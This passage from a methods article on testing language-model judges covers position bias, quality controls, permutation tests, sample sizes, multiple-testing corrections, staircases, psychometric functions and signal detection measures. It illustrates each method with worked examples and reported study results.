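Lowering the temperature reduces the variation between calls but can make the measurement worse. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it unless the tester wants to study the lower temperature. Suppose a judge catches an error in 40% of calls at one dose and 60% at the next. At temperature 0, it may miss the error every time at the lower dose and catch it every time at the higher one, so a gradual change looks like a sudden jump. The results also may not apply to the judge in use if it runs at a different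 temperature.

### Swapped positions

Repeating a call can't reveal a preference for one position, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same result every time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for both Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet the first position's share of wins was 19 percentage points from an even split for Qwen and 12.5 points for Gemini Flash. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference was only 0.2 points, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's, even within the same family.

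To detect such a preference, the tester runs every pair in both orders. If the two answers deserve a tie, there are three ways to get a false preference. The judge may choose the same answer both times, which means that something in the content attracts it. It may choose the same position both times and therefore a different answer each time. Or it may prefer one answer in one order and declare a tie in the other. Usami and colleagues add these up as

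false preference rate = content share + position share + ½ × one-sided share

The one-sided share counts half because only one of its two calls produced a preference. They applied this to 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements on a checklist:

| Judge | Same answer twice | Same position twice | One-sided | Tie twice | False preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
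| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

The first two judges have almost the same rate but need different treatment. Averaging over both orders cancels nearly all of Llama's false preferences, but it would still leave a winner in 27 pairs with Qwen2.5-14B. These preferences are false only according to the checklist, since one answer could be better in a way the checklist doesn't cover.

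Position bias can also be larger than the effect a tester is looking for. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answers came first. If the clean text always comes first in a dose-response test, the whole curve may shift by several points.

### A flaw the judge should catch

A judge that declares a tie every time would pass all the controls so far. To rule this out, the tester includes pairs with an obvious difference in quality. For the bridge article, the tester could pair the accurate summary with a summary of a different article.

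Usami and colleagues built a graded version of this control. They wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, and answers that met none of them, only the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. The better answer in a pair met every requirement that the worse one met, plus one to five more. With a gap of one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better answer 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B 100% and Qwen2.5-32B 94%. With a gap of five, all three were always right. Qwen2.5-14B's results warn against relying on this control alone, because this judge also picked a winner in nearly every pair that deserved a tie.

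Usami and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt. Its false preference rate on the equal pairs fell from .258 to 0, but its detection rate for the smallest gap also fell, from .940 to .500, and the lost detections became ties. The stricter prompt may have raised the judge's threshold for stating a preference without reducing its ability to detect the difference. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as criterion and d′. Usami and colleagues tested too few conditions under the strict prompt to tell which had changed, and they did not randomise the order of the prompts.

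For this reason they set two separate requirements, or gates, in the main study of 102 questions. For the first, the data had to show a false-preference rate below 5% on identical texts. For the second, which tested usefulness, the judge compared the better answer with a worse one of similar length. A tie, a wrong choice or an unreadable reply counted as a failure, and the lower 95% confidence bound on the success rate had to reach .75.

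| Judge | Prompt | Preferences between copies | Better answer chosen | Lower bound | Usefulness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0/102 | .824 | .779 | Pass |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0/102 | .588 | .539 | Miss |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0/102 | .873 | .833 | Pass |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0/102 | .794 | .745 | Miss |

Someone who had tested only identical texts would have considered all four combinations equally good. The misses differ in how much they matter, though. Qwen3.6 missed by .005, too little to make it useless. Qwen2.5's strict prompt produced 67 ties in 204 comparisons, versus one with the neutral prompt, but it also cut wrong choices from 35 to 16. Someone who can have a person review the ties might prefer the strict prompt. In reinforcement learning, where a tie gives the model nothing to learn from, the neutral prompt would probably be better.

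A judge can also pass only the usefulness gate. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt had a lower bound of .853 but twice preferred one of two identical texts. A judge can even pass both gates and still judge one kind of text poorly. In a test on 485 new questions, a Qwen3.5 judge passed both gates under the strict prompt, but on questions about following precise instructions it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 calls. A tester who cares about one kind of text should check the judge's results on that kind separately.

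The software that collects and parses the replies also needs to be checked. Usami and colleagues required at least 99% of replies to be readable and reported no results for judges that fell short. One judge wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in code formatting that the parser did not accept. Anand found that some reasoning models returned nothing because the limit on reply length left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. Dropping unreadable or empty replies can distort the curve if they are more common at high doses.

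### Separating the effect of a change from noise

Once the tester knows that a judge's output varies between calls, comparing one score before a change with one score after it is no longer enough. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, presented a procedure for this at the machine-learning conference ICML. They designed it for models that write free text:

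1. Collect k replies to the original prompt and k replies to the altered one.
2. Measure how similar the replies to the original are to each other, which shows how much they vary by chance.
3. Measure how similar they are to the replies to the altered prompt.
4. Calculate how far apart these two sets of similarities are. Call this T.
5. Pool all 2k replies, split them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate T. Repeat this B times.

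If the change had no effect, the labels "original" and "altered" are arbitrary, and the real T should look like the T of a random split. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random splits with T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

For a judge that returns a number, the difference between the two average scores can replace the similarity measure. Suppose the judge scores the clean summary five times and gives 8, 8, 9, 8 and 8, then gives the version with a false statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The averages are 8.2 and 7.2. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, few enough to check all of them. In 5 of the 252, the average of the group labelled "clean" is higher by at least one point, so p = 5/252, or about 0.02, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

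Avoiding the similarity measure removes a weakness, because results can depend on the embedding model (a program that turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings). Rauba and colleagues told models to answer a medical question in a role such as doctor or comedian, and expected the medical roles to change the answers little. None of the four medical roles made a significant difference with one embedding model, but all four did with three others. T is above zero even when nothing has changed, so a tester has to compare it with the random splits to interpret it. For GPT-4, T was 0.22 for "doctor", which was not significant, and 0.32 for "comedian", which was.

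A small p-value for one summary shows only that the judge responds to that edit in that summary. Showing that it responds to false statements in general requires more summaries. A large p-value doesn't show that a change had no effect, so it can't confirm the flat curve that the tester hopes to find for a nuisance feature. It is better to choose a tolerance beforehand and check that the whole confidence interval for the score change lies inside it.

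*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) combines such bounds with known doses. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all, and used model judges to see whether the models' behaviour changed. Two samples from the same unchanged model showed no difference, as expected. For a model that reasons before answering, the answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model changed steadily with the dose. A flat curve may therefore depend on a setting such as reasoning, so a tester whose judge can run with or without it should test the mode in use, or both.

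### How many items and repetitions

Ten items are too few for almost any conclusion. If a judge catches the flaw in 8 of 10 summaries, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so the judge could be missing half of the flaws or very few. The usual formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly here because it gives an upper limit of 105%.

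For a control where every failure counts, the tester needs at least 59 independent items without a failure to put the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 5%. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failure in n items would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If one item fails, the tester needs 93 items, and if two fail, 124. gpt-oss-120b did not pass because its two failures in 102 items, a rate of 2%, give an upper bound of 6.0%. With no failures in 102, the bound is 2.9%.

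Repeating calls is no substitute for new items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total variance into data variance, which comes from the choice of items, and prediction variance, which comes from the randomness of the output. Averaging over repeated calls reduces only the prediction variance. With n items, K calls per item and a correlation of ρ between calls on the same item, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information is

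n × K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

For 50 items repeated five times with a correlation of 0.8 between repetitions, the effective sample size is 250 / 4.2, or about 60. The 200 extra calls are therefore worth about ten extra items, and even unlimited repetitions would raise the total only to 62.5. If the correlation is 0.2, the same 250 calls are worth about 139 items, so repetition helps much more when the judge is noisy. A pilot run with a few calls per item shows which case applies.

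The same reasoning applies to any group of related texts. The four damaged copies of one summary share its topic, length and style, so they are not four independent items. Kaplan asked each of 30 questions in six wordings and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, since the 180 prompts were not independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

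Pairing works in the tester's favour. If the judge scores the clean and damaged versions of the same summary, the tester can analyse the difference for each summary, and whatever makes one summary better than another largely cancels. Miller gives the variance of a difference as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose scores vary between summaries with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scores of a summary's clean and damaged versions have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the difference is then 4 + 4 − 6.4 = 1.6, compared with 8 for unrelated summaries. For an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of half a point at the 5% level, the tester needs about 51 summaries, each scored in both versions. Without pairing, the tester would need about 251 clean summaries and 251 different damaged ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, automates a similar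 calculation for results that are either right or wrong.

Testing a judge on more items doesn't make it representative of other judges. Anand had nine judges score answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) and calculated how reliably one judge could tell the systems apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the MT-Bench questions, reliability with a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many questions it scored, because judges disagree about which systems are better. Leaving out three judges that few people would choose today, such as a deliberately weak one, raised the limit to 0.80. In pairwise comparison, the limit was close to 1. The limit matters for conclusions about model judges in general, but not for tests of one particular judge.

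### Order of the calls and correction for many tests

If the tester runs all the clean texts in the morning and all the damaged ones in the afternoon, a change in the provider's software at noon will look like an effect of the damage. Shuffling the order of the calls prevents this. Shuffling within blocks that each contain the same mix of doses also keeps any one dose from falling mostly at the start by chance.

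Usami and colleagues ran an early experiment on a fixed schedule and then repeated it in a balanced order, in which each type of call followed every other type equally often. All 816 valid verdicts came out the same, so the schedule had not distorted that experiment. A tester can only learn this from a second run, whereas shuffling the calls from the start takes no extra effort.

A perturbation test with many features and doses is likely to produce some significant results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping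 at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so it allows more false alarms than the other two methods.

For example, if five features have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, Bonferroni accepts only the smallest, Holm accepts two and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search for features to examine further, since a false alarm there only leads to some extra work. Holm is better for deciding whether to adopt a judge.

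Such corrections increase the number of items needed. Usami and colleagues tested four combinations of judge and prompt together, so Holm's strictest step required a p-value of 0.0125. Reaching that takes 86 items without a failure instead of 59. In their main experiment with roles, Rauba and colleagues ran 72 tests, one for each pairing of eight roles with nine models, and 18 were significant before any correction. Chance alone would produce about four, so most of the 18 are probably real, but there is no way to tell which ones.

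### One feature at a time or several together

The simplest design changes only one feature. Its results are easy to interpret, but they hold only for the setting tested. A factorial design combines every level of one feature with every level of another, so it shows whether the effect of one feature depends on the level of the other, which is called an interaction.

Usami and colleagues' main study crossed two prompts with two answer orders. These are the percentages of comparisons in which Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer:

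| Prompt | Order AB | Order BA |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 87.3 | 77.5 |
| Strict | 46.1 | 71.6 |

A tester who used only order AB would conclude that the strict prompt causes a drop of 41 percentage points, while one who used only order BA would find a drop of 6 points. The average, 23.5 points, describes neither order well. The interaction was highly significant even after Holm's correction, although Usami and colleagues could not rule out that earlier calls or a change in the serving software contributed to it. Qwen3.6 had no significant interaction.

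The obvious features to cross in a dose-response test are the target feature and a nuisance feature that often occurs with it. For example, crossing five doses of false statements with two layouts requires ten versions of each summary and shows whether untidy formatting makes the judge less likely to notice errors. Every version has both a dose and a layout, so each comparison uses all the data.

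Full factorial designs quickly become too large. Five features at five doses each make 3,125 versions of every text, compared with 21 if the tester changes one feature at a time. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) calculated how much extra combinations would reduce the standard error on a safety benchmark. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut it by 49% at 9 times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing recommends a small pilot to find which factors matter. For a test of one judge, a reasonable plan is to test every dose of each feature separately and cross only the pairs of features that seem likely to interact.

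### Choosing the next dose from the last result

Fixed doses waste effort if most of them are far from the threshold. An adaptive method uses the verdicts so far to choose the next dose. The best-known is the staircase, also from psychophysics. The experimenter makes the difference smaller after a correct answer and larger after a wrong one, so the trials concentrate near the threshold.

Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, explain where a staircase settles. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, Δ⁻ the step down after a correct answer and Δ⁺ the step up after a wrong one. The average movement per trial is

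Δ⁺(1 − p) − Δ⁻p

This is zero when Δ⁺/Δ⁻ = p/(1 − p). With equal steps, p is 50%, which is a sensible threshold for a judge that answers "error" or "no error", provided it seldom reports errors in clean texts. But a pairwise judge, which must choose one of two texts, would be right 50% of the time by guessing. It is right more often than wrong at any dose it can detect, so the dose keeps falling until the two texts are practically identical. The tester would then report a threshold near zero and conclude that the judge is extremely sensitive. Lilljebjörn and colleagues criticise an earlier study of car acceleration for using equal steps in a two-way choice.

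The solution is to make the step up larger than the step down. For a threshold of 75% correct, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the tester might add three false statements after a wrong verdict and remove one after a correct verdict. Lilljebjörn and colleagues had professional truck testers compare pairs of accelerations and used a ratio of 2, which settles at 67% correct. They fitted a curve to all the answers instead of averaging the points where the staircase changed direction. If the judge may declare a tie and ties count as misses, guessing no longer gives 50% correct, so the tester has to recalculate the chance level.

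Staircases need some adjustment for model judges. A judge at temperature 0 may give almost the same verdict each time it is given the same text, so each trial should use a new item, with the order of the two texts chosen at random. Every item then needs a checked version at every dose the staircase might reach. A nuisance feature that doesn't affect the judge's verdicts has no threshold, so the staircase will climb to the highest dose and stay there.

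Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible threshold and choose the dose whose verdict should reduce the uncertainty most. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, write this expected information gain as

EIG(x) = E[H(θ) − H(θ | x, y)]

where x is the dose, y the verdict, θ the unknown threshold and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8 false statements, and the judge always catches errors at or above it. Testing two statements rules out half of the possibilities whatever the verdict, a gain of 1 bit. Testing one statement settles the question a quarter of the time but otherwise leaves three possibilities, for an average gain of 0.81 bits. Two is therefore the better choice. With a real judge each verdict is less certain and the gains are smaller, but the calculation is the same.

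ALINE trains a neural network on simulated experiments to plan the whole series of doses, because choosing the best next dose each time does not always give the best series. It can also focus on one unknown, such as the threshold, and ignore others.

Adaptive methods help most when each altered text takes a lot of work, for instance because an expert has to check it. When texts are easy to produce and check, fixed doses are often more practical, because the tester can send all the calls at once instead of waiting for each verdict. Fixed doses also require fewer assumptions. Both staircases and the usual Bayesian methods assume that a larger dose is easier to detect, which was not true of the mathematics judges that accepted more solutions when the same wrong number appeared throughout. In such a case, an adaptive method could settle on one range of doses and never test the doses where detection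 gets worse again.

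## Testing for a trend and locating the point of failure

With verdicts at every dose, the tester can check whether the judge responds to the damage and estimate the threshold, the amount of damage needed for a response. Fitting a straight line to the verdicts is enough to check for a response. To estimate the threshold, the tester needs to fit an S-shaped curve and distinguish a judge that can't detect a flaw from one that is reluctant to report it.

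### A test for a downward slope

Khomiakov and Frellsen's procedure for deciding whether to trust a judge with a task is:

1. Measure the judge's performance on clean inputs.
2. Choose a series of noise levels, from weak to strong.
3. At each level, add noise to the inputs, run the judge and record its performance. Repeat this several times.
4. Fit a straight line through all the results.
5. Accept the judge for this task only if the line slopes down significantly.

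The line is

P = β₀ + β₁n + error

where P is the performance in one run, n is the noise level, β₀ is the expected performance without noise and β₁ is the change per unit of noise. The null hypothesis is that β₁ is zero or positive. Dividing the estimate of β₁ by its standard error gives a t-statistic, and the tester rejects the null hypothesis if t is far enough below zero. The test is one-sided because only a decline counts.

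For example, judge A scored the bridge summary 9, 8, 7, 5 and 2 when it contained 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false statements, respectively. The fitted line falls by 0.875 points per false statement, with t = −22.9. With five results, any t below −2.35 is significant at the 5% level.

In Khomiakov and Frellsen's experiments, the judge was GPT-5-mini, which labelled data rather than grading answers. Four datasets contained texts, such as film reviews, and the judge had to name the sentiment. The noise for these was dropped words, swapped letters and typing errors. The other datasets were tables, with tasks such as identifying an iris's species from measurements of its flowers, and the noise was random error added to the numbers. The judge saw 20 solved examples each time, and each noise level had five runs.

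| Kind of task | Tasks with a significant decline |
|---|---|
| Text classification | 4 of 4 |
| Classification from tables | 49 of 138 (36%) |
| Predicting a number from tables | 5 of 21 (24%) |

Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a flat line as a warning, because a judge that performs equally well on heavily corrupted data may be relying on shortcuts or memorised associations.

### Uneven declines and flat lines

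The slope can be negative even if performance rose at some steps. Khomiakov and Frellsen start from a stricter hypothesis, that performance should never rise with more noise and should fall at least once. They describe the straight line as a practical substitute for testing this. Suppose a judge scores the five bridge summaries 9, 6, 8, 5 and 2. It gives the summary with two false statements two more points than the one with one, but the slope is −0.8 with t = −4.2, so the judge passes.

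The slope is also a poor way to compare judges. Judge B, which gave 9, 9, 9, 6 and 2, missed the first two errors, but its slope of −0.95 is steeper than judge A's because its scores drop so much at the high doses.

Isotonic regression finds the closest curve that never rises, without assuming a straight line. If two neighbouring averages are in the wrong order, it replaces both with their mean, so 9, 6, 8, 5, 2 becomes 9, 7, 7, 5, 2. A large gap between the raw averages and the fitted curve suggests that the decline is uneven.

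Some of the 49 declines in table classification may be due to chance. Khomiakov and Frellsen tested each dataset with two kinds of noise, one that preserved the correlations between columns and one that didn't. Performance fell with both kinds in 32 datasets and with only one in 17. If noise had no effect on any dataset, testing 138 datasets twice at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result in about 13 of them, assuming the tests are independent. The published labels also don't always match the p-values. For instance, the superconductivity dataset is labeled sensitive to both kinds of noise, even though its p-values are about 0.20.

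A flat line is harder to interpret than a falling one, because a judge that is already guessing can't get much worse and will produce a flat line however much noise is added. On clean data, median accuracy was 62% for the datasets with flat lines and 69% for the others. This fits the explanation, but the 95% interval for the difference (−4 to 19 points) includes zero.

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the accuracy expected from guessing also explains why IMDB film reviews had the shallowest slope among the text datasets, at −0.21. IMDB has two labels, so guessing gives 50%, while the Yelp reviews have five labels and a slope of −0.41. However, SST-2 also has two labels, and its slope was the steepest of all at −0.42. Text length may explain more, because SST-2 consists of single sentences, while an IMDB review can run to several paragraphs, so more clues survive the corruption.

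Noise may also leave a judge's performance unchanged because it removes nothing the judge needs. The prompts showed at most ten columns of each table. Performance declined on 23 of the 48 datasets with ten or fewer columns but on only 1 of the 17 with more than 50. In a wide table, the ten visible columns may reveal little about the answer even without noise. A good judge should ignore noise in irrelevant columns. Training an ordinary statistical classifier on the same columns can help explain a flat line. If noise lowers the classifier's accuracy but not the judge's, the judge is probably not using those columns.

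### Fitting a detection curve

Neither a slope nor an isotonic curve separates a judge's threshold from its false alarms and its occasional misses of obvious flaws. Psychophysicists do this with a psychometric function, which gives the probability of detection at each dose:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(β(x − α))

For a judge that says whether a summary contains an error, the parts are:

- ψ(x) is the probability that the judge flags a summary with x errors.
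- F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
- α is the dose at the midpoint of the rise.
- β sets how steep the rise is.
- γ is the floor, the rate at which the judge would flag summaries even without any evidence of an error.
- λ is the lapse rate, the share of summaries the judge fails to flag however many errors they contain.

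Suppose γ = 0.05, λ = 0.10, α = 2 errors and β = 1.5. At four errors, β(x − α) is 3 and F(3) is 0.953, so the judge flags 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.953 = 86% of summaries. At 0, 1, 2 and 8 errors, it flags about 9%, 21%, 48% and 90%. Setting ψ = 0.75 and solving for x gives a 75% threshold of about three errors.

The judge flags 9% of clean summaries rather than 5% because the logistic curve is slightly above zero at x = 0. Using the logarithm of the dose removes this discrepancy, since the curve then approaches γ as the dose approaches zero.

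This judge has no 95% threshold because it flags at most 90% of summaries, however many errors they contain. A tester who leaves λ out of the formula assumes that the judge always catches a summary with enough errors. Fitting the misses at eight errors then usually makes the whole curve less steep, which can also shift the threshold.

For a pairwise judge that must pick one of two texts, γ is 0.5 because guessing is right half the time. The curve then runs from 50% to 1 − λ, so testers often use 75% as the threshold.

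Fitting all four parameters requires doses in every part of the curve. Clean texts help to determine γ, very bad texts determine λ, and α and β require at least two doses on the rising part. If the judge flags nothing at one dose and everything at the next, the data show only that the threshold lies between those two doses.

### Discriminability and criterion

Suppose two judges each check equal numbers of clean and damaged summaries. The first flags 84% of the damaged summaries and 16% of the clean ones, while the second flags 50% and 2.3%. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, so the second judge looks worse.

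Signal detection theory assumes that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence of an error, and that the judge flags the text if the evidence exceeds a limit. The evidence varies from text to text, and is stronger on average for damaged texts. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages for damaged and clean texts, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the limit relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate (the share of damaged texts flagged) and FA for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are

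d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first judge has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. The second has d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = 1. They separate damaged from clean texts equally well, but the second has a higher threshold for flagging a text. A developer could probably improve the second judge's accuracy just by lowering that threshold.

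The criterion also affects the threshold. The table shows what would happen to the judge in the previous example if a stricter prompt raised its criterion by one standard deviation without changing d′.

| Errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, original prompt | 9% | 21% | 48% | 86% | 90% |
| Flagged, stricter prompt | 1% | 3% | 14% | 53% | 61% |
| d′, either prompt | – | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

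The 50% threshold moves from about two errors to almost four, even though the judge can distinguish damaged texts from clean ones just as well as before. The tester needs both the false-alarm rate on clean texts and the hit rate at each dose to notice this.

If the judge never flags a clean text, z(FA) is minus infinity and d′ is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of flagged texts and 1 to the total, so 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5/21. With this correction, a judge that makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 4.0 on 20 clean and 20 damaged texts, and about 5.2 on 100 of each. Very high values of d′ therefore depend mostly on sample size.

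### Moving the criterion

Two studies from 2026 applied these measures to language models, though neither tested judges. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) examines whether models recognise when an action is warranted. On an existing test of when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

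To compare criteria between models, Dong and colleagues built 1,880 questions with graded amounts of evidence. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool is wise. The score, computed by a rule, is how much closer to normal the tool would bring the situation. For example, a humidifier that adds 2 brings a very dry room from −2 to 0, for a score of +2. An industrial dehumidifier that subtracts 3 takes the same room to −5, for a score of −3. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score. The curve's slope measured sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crossed 50% measured the criterion.

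Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. But the models responded to whether a tool would help, not how much, and none answered "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A judge with this pattern would detect that an answer had become worse, but not how much worse.

Most of the criteria were conservative, but in 9 of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so the crossing point exists only on the fitted curve. The formula has no lapse rate, so a model that accepts only 40% of even the best actions appears to have a very high threshold. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign and rank of the criterion.

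A preference for the word "no" can also look like caution. Dong and colleagues detected this by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, this preference accounted for nearly all the apparent caution. A tester can also reverse the question for a judge. Suppose the threshold is four errors when the prompt asks "Does this summary contain an error?" and two when it asks "Is this summary free of errors?" A preference for "no" raises the first threshold and lowers the second. If the two shifts are equal, the threshold without the preference is three errors.

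In another experiment, Dong and colleagues added a signal to a model's internal activations that made it more likely to act, then trained the original model to imitate the altered one. This moved the criterion in all four models tested. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but for two of the models the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful change. Accuracy on new questions rose by one to five points because all four models had been too conservative at the start.

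Changing ordinary settings may affect more than the criterion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) analysed 168,000 answers to factual questions from three small models at seven temperatures, using the average log-probability of the words in an answer as the measure of evidence. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion, but it also separated the evidence for correct and incorrect answers more clearly. The answers also got worse, with one model's accuracy falling from 59% to 34%. A system prompt that asked for caution hardly moved the criterion and reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. A tester who tells a judge to be strict should therefore measure d′ again instead of assuming that only the criterion has changed.

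Cacioli also found that the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones, whereas the formula for d′ assumes equal variation. Something similar could easily happen with a judge, since some errors are much more noticeable than others. A common generalisation of d′ is

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

where s is the standard deviation for clean texts divided by the one for damaged texts. If s = 0.6, within the range Cacioli found for the ratio in these models, the two judges with equal d′ are no longer equal. The first gets 1.9 and the second 1.5.

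To estimate s, a tester needs hit and false-alarm rates at several criteria. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, this takes no extra calls. The tester can count every summary scored below 9 as flagged, then every summary scored below 8, and so on, calculating both rates each time.

### Beams past the point of collapse

In most tests of judges, nobody knows exactly how serious a flaw is. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, avoided this problem with engineering designs that have a calculable breaking point. One family of problems concerned steel beams that collapse above a certain load, and the other concerned turbine disks that burst above a certain speed. Two independent programs computed each limit. The dose is the margin

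m = stated load or speed / limit − 1

A beam with a collapse limit of 1.701 and a stated load of 2.211 is loaded 30% above its limit. The researchers also included designs loaded below their limits by similar margins, to count false alarms.

The models had to calculate several quantities for each design and finish with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". For the beams, three of the four quantities don't depend on the stated load. The fourth is the bending moment that remains after loading and unloading, which has no valid value if the beam collapses. The prompt didn't mention that some designs were impossible, but it told the models to answer "cannot solve" if they couldn't give a valid answer.

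In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested 12 models in 4,860 calls. They also asked each model ten separate questions that required it to calculate the limit, and counted a result as precise enough if its error was less than half the margin in the original design. The table shows results for seven of the models on the main set, which has beams up to 30% past the limit and disks up to 6% past it.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Possible designs wrongly rejected | Limits calculated precisely |
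|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 9/10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19/20 | 10/18 | 18/38 | 8/10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Opus 5 | 1/20 | 9/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0/20 | 5/18 | 0/38 | 9/10 |

The last three models accepted beams 10 to 30% past collapse, although they could calculate the limit precisely. The largest median error for any model was 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. The calculations came from separate calls, so they don't show what a model computed when it accepted a particular beam, but they rule out a general inability to find the limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash's misses also include five impossible beams for which it returned no answer.

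GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 impossible beams and Fable 5.1 rejected 15, but GPT-6-Luna also rejected 15 of the 20 possible beams. With the correction for zero counts, its d′ on beams is about 0.8, compared with 2.6 for Fable.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol also rejected all 32 impossible designs in a finer set that went down to 0.01% past the limit. One beam that Opus 5.5 rejected had a limit of 1.68934 and a stated load of 1.68951. Yang and Wang fitted psychometric functions to the results, but they could not estimate the midpoint for these two models because neither model failed at any dose. The data show only that the threshold is at or below 0.01%.

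Results at very small margins also depend on whether a model treats the numbers in the problem as exact, which the original text didn't specify. If the dimensions and loads are rounded measurements, every main-set beam up to 3% past the limit could be safe. The misses at 10% and 30% are more informative about practical safety.

Fable 5.1's results show why the fit needs a lapse rate. In one set of beams, the model rejected none of the six that were 0.03% past the limit and all six that were 0.1% past it, which suggests a sharp threshold between the two. But it missed some larger violations elsewhere, and the fit to all its beam results gives a lapse rate of 17%. Reporting only the threshold would make the model look more reliable than it is.

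### One model with two thresholds

Yang and Wang then asked about new designs using two prompts. In one, they requested all the quantities, as before, with clearer instructions for declining. In the other, they asked only whether the beam could carry the load without collapsing, or whether the disk could reach the speed without bursting. They stated in the new problems that all the data were exact. The table shows how many impossible designs the models accepted. Opus 5 answered questions about beams and disks, and Gemini only about beams.

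| Model | Full answer, one status | Full answer, a status for each quantity | Feasibility question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 21/40 | 20/40 | 0/40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 |

Neither model rejected a possible design in any of these formats. The difference between formats was largest close to the limit. Of the ten beams that were 0.03% or 0.1% past collapse, Opus 5 rejected none in the full-answer format with a single status, and all ten when asked only about feasibility. Its threshold for these beams is therefore above 0.1% in the first format and below 0.03% in the second.

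The full replies show that Opus 5 often found the problem. Of the 21 impossible designs it accepted with a single status, it stated the violation for ten and printed a limit below the stated load or speed for another five. Software that reads only the status would record all 21 as solved.

Yang and Wang tested several explanations, and none was sufficient:

- The original beam problems didn't say which of two sections determined the strength at the middle support. When the researchers added this rule and declared the numbers exact, Opus 5 went from rejecting none of the 20 impossible beams to rejecting five. It still accepted 15, and stated in 13 of those replies that the design was infeasible.
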